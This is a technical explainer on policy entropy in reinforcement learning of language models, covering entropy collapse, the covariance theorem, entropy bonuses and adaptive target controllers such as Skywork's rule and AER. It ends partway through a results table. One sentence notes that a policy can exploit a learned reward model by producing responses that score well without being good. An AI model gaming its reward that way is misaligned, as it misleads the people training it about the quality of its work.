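# Policy entropy as a signal for scheduling exploration in reinforcement learning of language models

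## What is policy entropy, and what does it have to do with exploration?

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text, averaged over the responses it writes. Engineers watch it while they train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than from examples to copy. In most such runs, entropy falls quickly and the model's attempts at a given problem grow more alike. Many training methods therefore track entropy during the run and adjust a setting in response, so that the model tries more or less varied solutions.

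A learner that improves by trial faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means repeating whatever has earned the most reward so far, and exploring, which means trying something whose reward is still unknown. It needs both, because without exploration it settles on the first passable habit it finds, and without exploitation it gains nothing from what it has learned. The balance matters mainly while the learner is still searching for a solution. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best final policy for a finite decision problem can be fully deterministic. Successful learning therefore involves some loss of entropy, and the concern is that it may happen too early.

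### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes how this applies to a language model. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model adds the token to the text and repeats the process until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. It usually receives a reward only after it stops.

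Entropy gets so much attention in this setting because the policy is the only source of randomness, leaving aside models that call outside tools. When a language model picks a token, that token is always added to the text, whereas a robot's step can have an uncertain outcome if the floor is slippery. If the policy puts all its probability on one token at every position, the same prompt produces the same response every time and exploration stops.

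The probabilities come from a neural network that outputs one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\pi(v \mid s_t)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before position $t$, and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Temperature 2 flattens these to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, while temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Temperature changes how often the less likely tokens are sampled, but not the ranking of the tokens or the network itself.

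### From samples to an update

A rollout is a complete response that the model samples during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each rollout and returns the reward. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 to a maths response whose final answer matches the reference and −1 to any other. A policy can exploit a learned reward model by finding responses that score well without being good, and a fixed rule like DAPO's avoids this problem.

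A raw reward is not yet very informative, since a correct answer to an easy question deserves less credit than a correct answer to a hard one. The advantage makes the correction: it measures how much better or worse a response did than some baseline. The algorithm GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the model's own attempts. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original experiments) and computes

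$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. Every token of a response shares the same advantage. Take eight responses, two of them correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With six correct out of eight, a correct response would earn only 0.58. And if all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. This is one concrete way in which a lack of variety stalls training, because a group of near-identical responses will tend to receive identical rewards.

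The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage. How far it may go is the business of an older algorithm, PPO, whose objective GRPO inherits. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on one batch of samples, since sampling is expensive, but found that doing so naively often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy was to compare each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that produced the samples, and to cap the benefit of moving the ratio:

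$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ is the clipping range. With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage contributes gradient until its probability reaches 0.12, where the objective becomes flat. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability has fallen to 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, the full gradient remains when earlier steps have moved a probability in the wrong direction, so later steps can correct it. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no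 limit on the change in probability.

Many objectives also restrain the policy with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the divergence between the policy and a frozen reference copy from the objective, with a weight of 0.04, to keep the model from drifting too far from where it began. Later recipes often drop this term. *DAPO* omits it because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for models that solve maths problems with tools, also omits it, explicitly to make exploration easier.

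### Token entropy and policy entropy

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at one position:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid s_t)\,\log\pi(v\mid s_t)$$

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. For the three tokens above, it is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.80 nats. Raising $e$ to that power gives 2.2, so the uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three. If there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, the entropy is only 0.008 nats. Entropy also depends on temperature. With the logits of the original three tokens, it is 1.02 nats at temperature 2 and 0.35 at temperature 0.5.

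Policy entropy averages this quantity over positions, responses and questions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, write it as

$$\mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t\right]$$

with $x$ a question from the training set, $y$ a response that the model samples for it, and $|y|$ the response's length in tokens. Nobody can average over every response a model might write, so training software averages over the rollouts of the current batch, and this batch average is the entropy curve that training logs usually show. Conventions vary a little. The formula above gives each response equal weight, whereas *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) adds up the tokens of all responses before dividing, so that long responses count for more. The same work found that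 an estimate from training questions carries over well to questions the model has not seen.

Average policy entropy doesn't show how uncertainty is distributed across positions. An average of 0.25 nats could mean that the model is slightly uncertain at every position, or that it is certain at three positions in four and has an entropy of 1 nat at the fourth. Variety in tokens also doesn't guarantee variety in ideas, because a model can phrase the same solution method in many ways. Yang and colleagues raise this limitation for both temperature and entropy as exploration tools.

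### The entropy bonus

The classic way to keep a policy from narrowing too soon is to pay it for staying broad. An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy to the training objective, weighted by an entropy coefficient $\beta$:

$$J_{\text{total}}=J_{\text{reward}}+\beta\,\mathcal H(\pi)$$

Each update then pushes the policy towards both higher reward and a flatter distribution. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the bonus to train game-playing agents and reported that it improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on poor deterministic policies. They credit the idea to Williams and Peng, who found in 1991 that it was most useful on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Schulman and colleagues kept the bonus as an option in PPO, setting its coefficient to 0.01 for Atari games and leaving it out for simulated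 robotics tasks.

Neither the GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* nor the objective in *DAPO* has an entropy term, probably partly because a language model has so many possible actions. An Atari agent picks from at most 18 joystick moves, and a random one is seldom absurd. A language model picks from many thousands of tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense at any given position, and a bonus for flatter distributions does not distinguish promising alternatives from noise. Xu and colleagues similarly object that the bonus raises entropy indiscriminately. They add that it can let entropy grow too far late in training, and that optimisation may favour the bonus over the advantage, since the two terms are independent.

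The bonus can work despite these objections. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an openly released reasoning model, reports experiments in which a bonus with a well-chosen coefficient slowed the loss of entropy and improved test results. The results were sensitive to the coefficient, so the Skywork team adjusted it automatically during the run. Yang and colleagues found strong results in the literature both with and without a bonus and concluded that its value depends heavily on context. That seems the fairest reading of the mixed evidence. Recipe writers seem to leave the bonus out because a fixed coefficient is hard to set and because there are now other ways to control entropy.

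### Collapse and explosion

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in policy entropy to near zero, after which sampled responses hardly differ. Xu and colleagues recorded a typical case when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics with seven billion parameters, using GRPO. Policy entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and was soon close to zero. *DAPO* reports the same fall in its first runs, with nearly identical responses in some groups.

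Collapse can go unnoticed because the usual measure, pass@1, may rise while it happens. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any question on each attempt, while another always solves the same 40% of questions and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher pass@1, 40% against 30%, but its pass@8 is still 40%, while the first model's is 94%. Petrenko and colleagues describe collapse as a shift from the first kind of model towards the second, in which training concentrates probability on solutions the base model already favoured and neglects correct but rarer ones, raising pass@1 but lowering pass@k. That may be acceptable in a finished product, but it is a problem during training, because the policy can only reinforce solutions that it still samples.

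The opposite failure is entropy explosion, in which entropy rises uncontrollably and responses become incoherent. An early version of the *DAPO* recipe drifted toward it. Its loss gave each response the same total weight, so a single token in a very long response counted for little, and training barely penalised long responses full of gibberish and repeated words. Entropy and response length then rose together, which the developers judged unhealthy.

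High policy entropy doesn't prove that a model is exploring usefully, nor does a fall in entropy prove harm. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance improves while entropy falls in ordinary training with verifiable rewards, and verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide from an open-source training library, gives a simple formula linking the two. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) contrasts the common advice to avoid entropy collapse with experiments in which deliberately minimising entropy improved results, and asks whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance.

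### Measure, compare, adjust

To schedule exploration by entropy, the software computes policy entropy on the current batch at every step or every few steps, compares it with a desired value, and changes a training setting according to the difference. If the desired value is 0.30 nats and the batch's entropy is 0.20, the software might raise the entropy coefficient or the sampling temperature, widen the upper side of the clipping range, or choose different samples to learn from. The entropy of the next batch shows whether the change was enough. The desired value is called a target entropy if it stays fixed, or an entropy schedule if it follows a planned course over the run.

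Schulman and colleagues had already built a similar loop around KL divergence in a variant of PPO. After every update, they measured the divergence between the old and new policies. They halved the coefficient of the KL penalty when the divergence was below the target by more than a factor of 1.5, and doubled it when the divergence was above the target by more than that factor. The coefficient adjusted so quickly that its starting value hardly mattered. Even so, the variant's top score on the robotics tasks was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for plain clipping.

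Petrenko and colleagues argue for running such a loop on entropy throughout training. When they compared checkpoints from several algorithms, policies that had accumulated more entropy over the whole run tended to have higher test accuracy, and runs that differed only in their last steps performed about equally well. This correlation doesn't establish causation. But if it holds up, entropy should be planned over the whole run, since a single measurement at the end of training is not very informative.

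## Why does entropy fall during training, and what does the fall predict?

Entropy collapse is regular enough that researchers have fitted a curve to it. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models (models fresh from pretraining) from four families: Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and learned to solve maths or programming problems, with rewards computed by a program. The objective had no entropy bonus or KL penalty to keep entropy up.

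In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then fell slowly towards zero, while accuracy on test questions rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, in runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the shares were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training produced only 7% of the accuracy gain.

### One curve for the whole run

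When Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy against entropy, the points of each run fell close to a single curve:

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on the test questions, $\mathcal H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. A larger $a$ means that accuracy rises more for the same drop in entropy. When entropy reaches zero, its minimum, $e^{\mathcal H}$ equals 1, so accuracy cannot rise above $-a+b$. With invented values of $a=0.4$ and $b=0.9$, accuracy would be 39% at 0.25 nats and 48% at 0.05 nats, with a ceiling of 50%. The exponential is nearly a straight line over this narrow range, so its exact shape probably matters less than the fact that two constants describe more than 200 measurements.

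Cui and colleagues also used the curve for forecasting, fitting $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicting accuracy over the next 200. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. For final accuracy, it was 0.5 and 1.9 points respectively. These results are impressive, but less so given that 36 steps were about 15% of the run and, if these runs followed the average pattern, most of the improvement came in those steps. The formula also gives accuracy as a function of entropy, not time, so $a$ and $b$ alone predict only the ceiling, and forecasting accuracy at a particular step also requires the entropy at that step.

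Three algorithms that compute advantages differently produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, but changing the training data changed the curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size, and Cui and colleagues suggest using small models to predict the performance a large one will reach. They don't regard the law as universal. Other teams had seen entropy behave differently with other starting models or with responses that the policy had not generated. The ceiling applies only if entropy runs out, and Cui and colleagues attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

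A bound on the policy gradient gives a reason to expect a plateau near zero entropy. The gradient gives the direction and size of the update computed from the rewards. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows that, for softmax policies, the gradient's length is at most twice the policy entropy. A policy that is almost certain of every token can therefore hardly change, whatever rewards it receives. High entropy allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee that the gradient will be large or useful.

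### From logits to entropy

Why does entropy fall in the first place? Cui and colleagues answer with a short derivation, which they adapted from work by Jiacai Liu. Consider one position in a response, and write $\pi_v$ for the probability of token $v$ there. Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_v$. To a first approximation, the probability of token $v$ then changes by

$$\Delta\pi_v\approx\pi_v\,(\delta_v-\bar\delta),\qquad \bar\delta=\sum_u\pi_u\,\delta_u$$

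A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average $\bar\delta$. If every logit rose equally, nothing would change. Putting these changes into the definition of entropy gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_v\pi_v\,(\delta_v-\bar\delta)\log\pi_v=-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\bigl(\log\pi_v,\ \delta_v\bigr)$$

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be above their averages together, so entropy falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Entropy rises when the update mostly raises the logits of unlikely tokens.

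It remains to say which logits an update raises. Under the basic policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, the expected change is $\delta_v=\eta\,\pi_v A_v$, where $A_v$ is the advantage of choosing token $v$. This yields the covariance theorem:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\bigl(\log\pi_v,\ \pi_v A_v\bigr)$$

The three tokens from the previous section, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.80 nats, make this concrete. If an update raises the 0.7 token's logit by 0.5, its probability goes to 0.79 and entropy drops to 0.64 nats. The covariance here is 0.156, so the approximation predicts 0.65. If the update instead raises the 0.1 token's logit by the same amount, entropy climbs to 0.88. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect:

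| Token | Entropy after adding 0.5 to its logit | Entropy after subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7 | 0.64 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Probability 0.1 | 0.88 nats | 0.73 nats |

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* sorts all token updates into four cases. Rewarding a common token or punishing a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or punishing a common one raises it. Entropy collapses when the updates that lower it keep outweighing those that raise it.

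Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, showed that raising a single token's logit lowers entropy only if the token's probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy in nats. This threshold separates common tokens from rare ones. In the example, the entropy of 0.80 nats is equivalent to 2.2 equally likely choices, so the threshold is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. Only the token with probability 0.7 is above it.

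### Why the entropy-lowering updates win

The policy samples common tokens more often and so reinforces them more often, but this does not explain why entropy falls. In a GRPO step, rewarding the sampled token also shifts the logits of all the others, and Wang and colleagues derived the resulting change in entropy. Per unit of step size, rewarding the 0.7 token in the example lowers entropy by 0.14, while rewarding the 0.2 or the 0.1 token raises it by 0.33 or 0.32. Weighted by how often the policy samples each token, the common token contributes −0.10 on average and the two rarer tokens together contribute +0.10. Wang and colleagues proved that the effects cancel in this way for any distribution, as long as the policy being trained also produced the samples.

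To this order of approximation, then, entropy falls overall only if the advantage favours likely tokens. If the 0.7 token has an advantage of 0.43 and the other two have −1, so that the average is zero, entropy falls by 0.14 per unit of step size. Any model that is already fairly good at its task will be in this position, because its likely outputs are more often right. Petrenko and colleagues state more generally that if the base model's confidence already matches the reward, the covariance is positive and entropy declines, even when the algorithm uses each batch for only one update. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B. It was large at first, especially on easier questions, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive throughout.

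Entropy can fall steadily under GRPO even though the advantages average zero within each group. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base gave higher probability to its correct responses than to its wrong ones throughout training. Rewarding the correct responses therefore lowered entropy by more than punishing the wrong ones raised it. The process also reinforces itself, because a solution that gains probability appears more often in later batches and earns further reward.

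Experiments that remove one kind of update support this account. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, training only on correct responses made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on wrong ones kept it high. *UloRL* (2025), a training recipe for very long responses, narrows the cause further by excluding from training only the tokens in correct responses to which the model already gave a probability above a high threshold. Entropy then rose in all three models tested instead of falling.

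How fast entropy falls depends partly on the training set-up, including the number of updates per batch. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO with repeated updates lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while an algorithm with a single update per batch lost considerably less. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tried one, two and four updates per batch and found that more updates amplified the existing trend: entropy fell faster with the usual clipping range, and rose faster with a range that let it rise. They also found lower entropy after training on smaller or less varied sets of questions. The lower entropy did little harm to performance, since a model trained on about 600 questions performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

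The number format also affects entropy. Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the fall to software that rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits. This rounding makes training hit the upper limit of the clipping range too early, which holds back rare tokens. When they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format in a run that trained Qwen-3-8B to operate apps with the *DAPO* recipe, entropy rose instead of collapsing. They suspect that some of the collapses in earlier work were artefacts of this kind.

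### What the derivation leaves out

The covariance theorem assumes a tabular softmax policy, in which each token in each context has its own logit that training can adjust separately. In a neural network, all contexts share the same parameters, so an update meant for one context shifts the logits in others. The theorem is also a first-order result, so it ignores effects proportional to the square of the step size, and it does not account for clipping.

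Later analyses relax these assumptions one at a time. Petrenko and colleagues derived a version for arbitrary networks that weights each pair of tokens by the overlap between their gradients. If the gradients of different tokens don't overlap, the formula reduces to one much like Cui and colleagues'. Li and colleagues also drop the table of separate logits and assume only a small learning rate, but their result mainly predicts the direction of change. A response with positive advantage lowers entropy if its probability exceeds a certain baseline, and in their runs the average response's probability exceeded it.

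*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* extends the covariance formula to account for clipping and the separate entropy of each context. During ordinary GRPO training of three models, the correlation between the entropy changes predicted by the original formula and the actual changes was between about 0 and 0.05. The extended formula reached a correlation of around 0.4, or 0.61 to 0.72 when measured by rank. These results are compatible with the close match that Cui and colleagues reported, because their evidence was that the curves for covariance and entropy loss had similar shapes over a whole run, both starting high and then levelling off. A formula can reproduce that overall trend and still predict individual changes poorly. Correcting entropy step by step therefore requires the extended formula.

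The covariance also fails to predict how entropy changes under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on coin-toss rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The covariance predicts no change, because it is zero when the advantage is unrelated to how likely a response was. The paper attributes the changes to clipping combined with the neglected second-order terms. For a choice between two tokens without clipping, these terms lower entropy on average when the more likely token has a probability below 0.824 and raise it when the probability is higher.

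So nothing in the mechanism forces entropy downwards. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs of two four-billion-parameter models in which entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. They had deliberately picked settings that fail, with four updates per batch, so these runs are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Their estimate of the entropy change still ignored shared parameters and each update's effect on the responses the model writes next. Summed over training, it nonetheless followed the measured entropy until the collapse, with rank correlations between 0.756 and 0.951. When they discarded the updates that the estimate marked as strongly entropy-raising, all four model and dataset combinations remained stable for as long as they trained. When they also discarded the strongly entropy-lowering updates,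 collapse came earlier than with no filter.

### Does holding entropy up raise accuracy?

Cui and colleagues conclude from their curve that training needs entropy management to keep improving, but the curve alone can't support that. In a run without intervention, entropy and accuracy both depend on how far training has progressed, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth line even if neither affects the other. If the line did show cause and effect, it would be a reason to lower entropy, since accuracy is highest where entropy is zero. The case for keeping entropy high depends on the claim that accuracy would then have kept climbing past the ceiling, and the data include no runs that test this.

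*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy rose across several model families when training rewarded only low entropy, with no answer key. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they followed instructions badly, but models without that problem also improved. Lowering entropy does not always help, however. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, training on random rewards with clipping, which lowers entropy without teaching anything about correct answers, did not improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard competition problems. On easier problems, the same model improved without clipping while its entropy rose.

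Jin and colleagues ran the more relevant experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus whose coefficient adjusted automatically to keep entropy near its value before training. According to the fitted curve, accuracy should also have stayed near its starting value. Instead, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of the run without a bonus, whose entropy had collapsed. The fitted curve therefore describes training without intervention, and it did not hold when the bonus kept entropy up.

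The sign of the correlation between entropy and accuracy also varies by benchmark. Jin and colleagues trained on maths alone and correlated entropy with average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.89 for programming problems, +0.42 for AIME 2024 and +0.63 for a test of instruction following. Petrenko and colleagues found that accuracy correlates with the total entropy accumulated over a run, but that total can only grow, and later checkpoints tend to be more accurate simply because they have trained for longer. Their comparison of whole runs is better evidence. Algorithms that kept entropy steady beat those that lost it early, although the algorithms also differed in other ways.

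Cui and colleagues tried several ways to keep entropy from falling, with different effects on accuracy. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. Their methods Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain only a tiny share of tokens with very high covariance, raised entropy and beat plain GRPO by about 2 percentage points on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by up to 6.4 with a 32-billion-parameter one. They saw no relationship between entropy and accuracy across the entropy levels they produced, and they leave open whether a best level exists.

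## How does a controller hold entropy near a target?

The simplest way to keep entropy up is an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient, but a fixed coefficient rarely holds entropy at a chosen level. Cui and colleagues tried four values. The bonus had little influence at 0.0001 and 0.001, kept entropy steady without improving accuracy at 0.005, and made entropy explode at 0.01, only twice the coefficient that had kept it steady. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes sample answers to competition problems from a model whose entropy had exploded, and they are meaningless text.

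The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* tested a wider range of values and found none that worked. It continued training a 7-billion-parameter maths model with five fixed coefficients. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner for larger coefficients. Yet 0.005 had kept entropy steady for Cui and colleagues, and in an earlier Skywork trial it had given better test results than 0.001. In another pair of Skywork runs, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and differed only in the set of maths problems, entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

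The covariance result from the previous section suggests why a fixed entropy coefficient may not work throughout training. Rewards push entropy down hard at first and more gently later. A coefficient strong enough to balance the early push is too strong later, and one weak enough for later training lets entropy collapse early. The push also depends on the model and the questions, so a coefficient tuned on one setup may not work on another.

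In *LORE*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the shopping platform Taobao to judge whether a product matches a search query. They combined a fixed entropy bonus with several updates per batch. Entropy declined gradually until it passed a threshold. The bonus then grew larger than the main GRPO loss, entropy rose abnormally and training collapsed. They chose a wider clipping range instead.

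An entropy term normally shrinks as entropy falls, so it is odd that the bonus should take over when entropy is low. One possible cause, identified by the Skywork team, is that questions whose responses all earn the same reward contribute to the bonus but not to the main loss, so the bonus gains relative weight as such questions become more common. The recipe in *LORE* removes these questions from the batch, as Skywork does, so the collapse in *LORE* probably had another cause. One candidate is the form of the bonus. Lu and colleagues used the negative log-probability of whole sampled responses, which can grow without limit as those responses become less likely, whereas the entropy of a next-token distribution has a maximum.

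### Choosing a target instead of a coefficient

Researchers in robotics had met the same difficulty years earlier. Soft actor-critic is an algorithm that trains a policy to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible, and its first version needed a separately tuned coefficient for each task. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, explained why a good value is hard to find: the right coefficient depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and also changes as the policy improves. Their remedy was to let the user choose a minimum entropy $\mathcal H^\star$ and to treat it as a constraint:

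$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\bigl[-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathcal H^\star$$

In constrained optimisation, each constraint has a multiplier, a kind of price for violating it. Here the multiplier plays exactly the role of the entropy coefficient $\beta$, and the algorithm finds it by taking small gradient steps of size $\lambda$:

$$\beta\ \leftarrow\ \beta+\lambda\,(\mathcal H^\star-\mathcal H)$$

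The coefficient rises when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above, changing faster when the gap is larger. The constraint applies to entropy averaged over situations, so the policy can stay random where the best action is unclear and become nearly deterministic where it is obvious. Haarnoja and colleagues compared automatic tuning with a coefficient tuned by hand for each simulated robot and concluded that automatic tuning worked well on every task. The convergence proof relies on convexity assumptions that neural networks violate, so the main support for the method is that it works in practice.

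The Skywork team brought a simpler version to language models in May 2025. Their controller keeps an internal coefficient $c$, which starts at zero and moves by a fixed amount $\Delta$ after each training step $k$:

$$c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\Delta & \text{if } \mathcal H_k<\mathcal H^\star\\ c_k-\Delta & \text{if } \mathcal H_k>\mathcal H^\star\end{cases}\qquad\quad \beta_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } \mathcal H_k\le\mathcal H^\star\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

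Suppose the target is 0.2 nats, $\Delta$ is 0.005, and the first three batches have entropies of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.21. The first batch gets no bonus because $c$ is still zero, and the second gets one with a coefficient of 0.005. By the third batch $c$ has reached 0.010, but the bonus is off because entropy is above the target. A single increment is as large as a fixed coefficient that made entropy explode in the same family of models, but the controller can use increments of this size because it applies the bonus in short bursts.

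The printed rule has a flaw, though. If entropy starts well above the target, $c$ falls at every step and becomes negative. After 100 such steps $c$ would be −0.5, and when entropy dropped below the target, the entropy bonus would lower it further instead of raising it. The Skywork team state elsewhere that the coefficient is never negative, so their software presumably stops it at zero.

Under this rule, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed at or above 0.2 throughout training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Jin and colleagues used the same rule in the experiment whose results departed from the fitted curve between entropy and accuracy. For its most direct test, the Skywork team started from a run with four updates per batch, in which entropy had collapsed and test results were poor. Adding the controller prevented the collapse and improved the results, but entropy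 fluctuated, and the team advises against using the controller with that many updates per batch.

It is less clear whether a model needs the controller when each batch is used for only one update. One such Skywork run, with no entropy control, scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. The released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with the controller, scored 70.2% and 54.6% but did slightly worse in programming. The two runs also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the controller mainly helps training tolerate repeated updates on the same batch.

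### Adaptive Entropy Regularization

A preset target of 0.2 nats means different things for different models. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, measured the initial entropy of two Qwen models on easy and hard questions. It ranged from 0.93 to 1.44 nats at sampling temperature 1, and from 0.07 to 0.12 at temperature 0.6. A target of 0.2 would permit a large fall in the first case and demand an increase in the second. Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), which they first released in October 2025, therefore sets the target as a fraction $\kappa$ of the entropy $\mathcal H_0$ measured in the first training step:

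$$\mathcal H^\star=\kappa\,\mathcal H_0$$

With the default $\kappa=0.4$, a model with an initial entropy $\mathcal H_0$ of 0.60 nats gets a target of 0.24 nats. Since $\mathcal H_0$ is estimated from a single batch, any sampling error in it shifts the target for the whole run.

A global coefficient $\beta_t$ then moves up or down by a fixed step $\eta$, again 0.005, according to which side of the target entropy is on:

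$$\beta_{t+1}=\max\bigl\{0,\ \beta_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mathcal H^\star-\mathcal H_t)\bigr\}$$

The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The maximum keeps the coefficient from becoming negative, which fixes the flaw in Skywork's printed rule. When entropy rises above the target, Skywork's controller switches the bonus off, while AER lowers the coefficient one step at a time.

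Finally, AER divides the bonus unevenly among questions. Zhang and colleagues had found in preliminary runs that a stronger bonus helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question $q$, so the share of correct ones, $g(q)$, provides a free estimate of difficulty. For a pivot accuracy $\rho$ above zero, the question's own coefficient is

$$\beta_t(q)=\beta_t\cdot\frac{\max\{0,\ \rho-g(q)\}}{\rho}$$

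apart from a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. With the default pivot of 0.2, a question solved in one of eight attempts has $g=0.125$ and receives $(0.2-0.125)/0.2=0.375$ of the global coefficient. A question solved in half of its attempts receives none, and so does one solved in two of eight. With groups of eight, then, only questions with no success or a single success get any bonus.

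AER gives the full entropy bonus to questions that the model never solves. The advantages on these questions are all zero, so the bonus is the only thing that trains the model on them. Skywork discards these questions, among others, on the view that a bonus without a reward signal can destabilize training. AER keeps them so that the bonus will make the policy try more varied answers where its current ones never succeed.

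### What AER gained

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems and tested them on the benchmarks AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500. The models' average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training method | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@32 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.8 | 61.5 | 33.1 | 66.6 |
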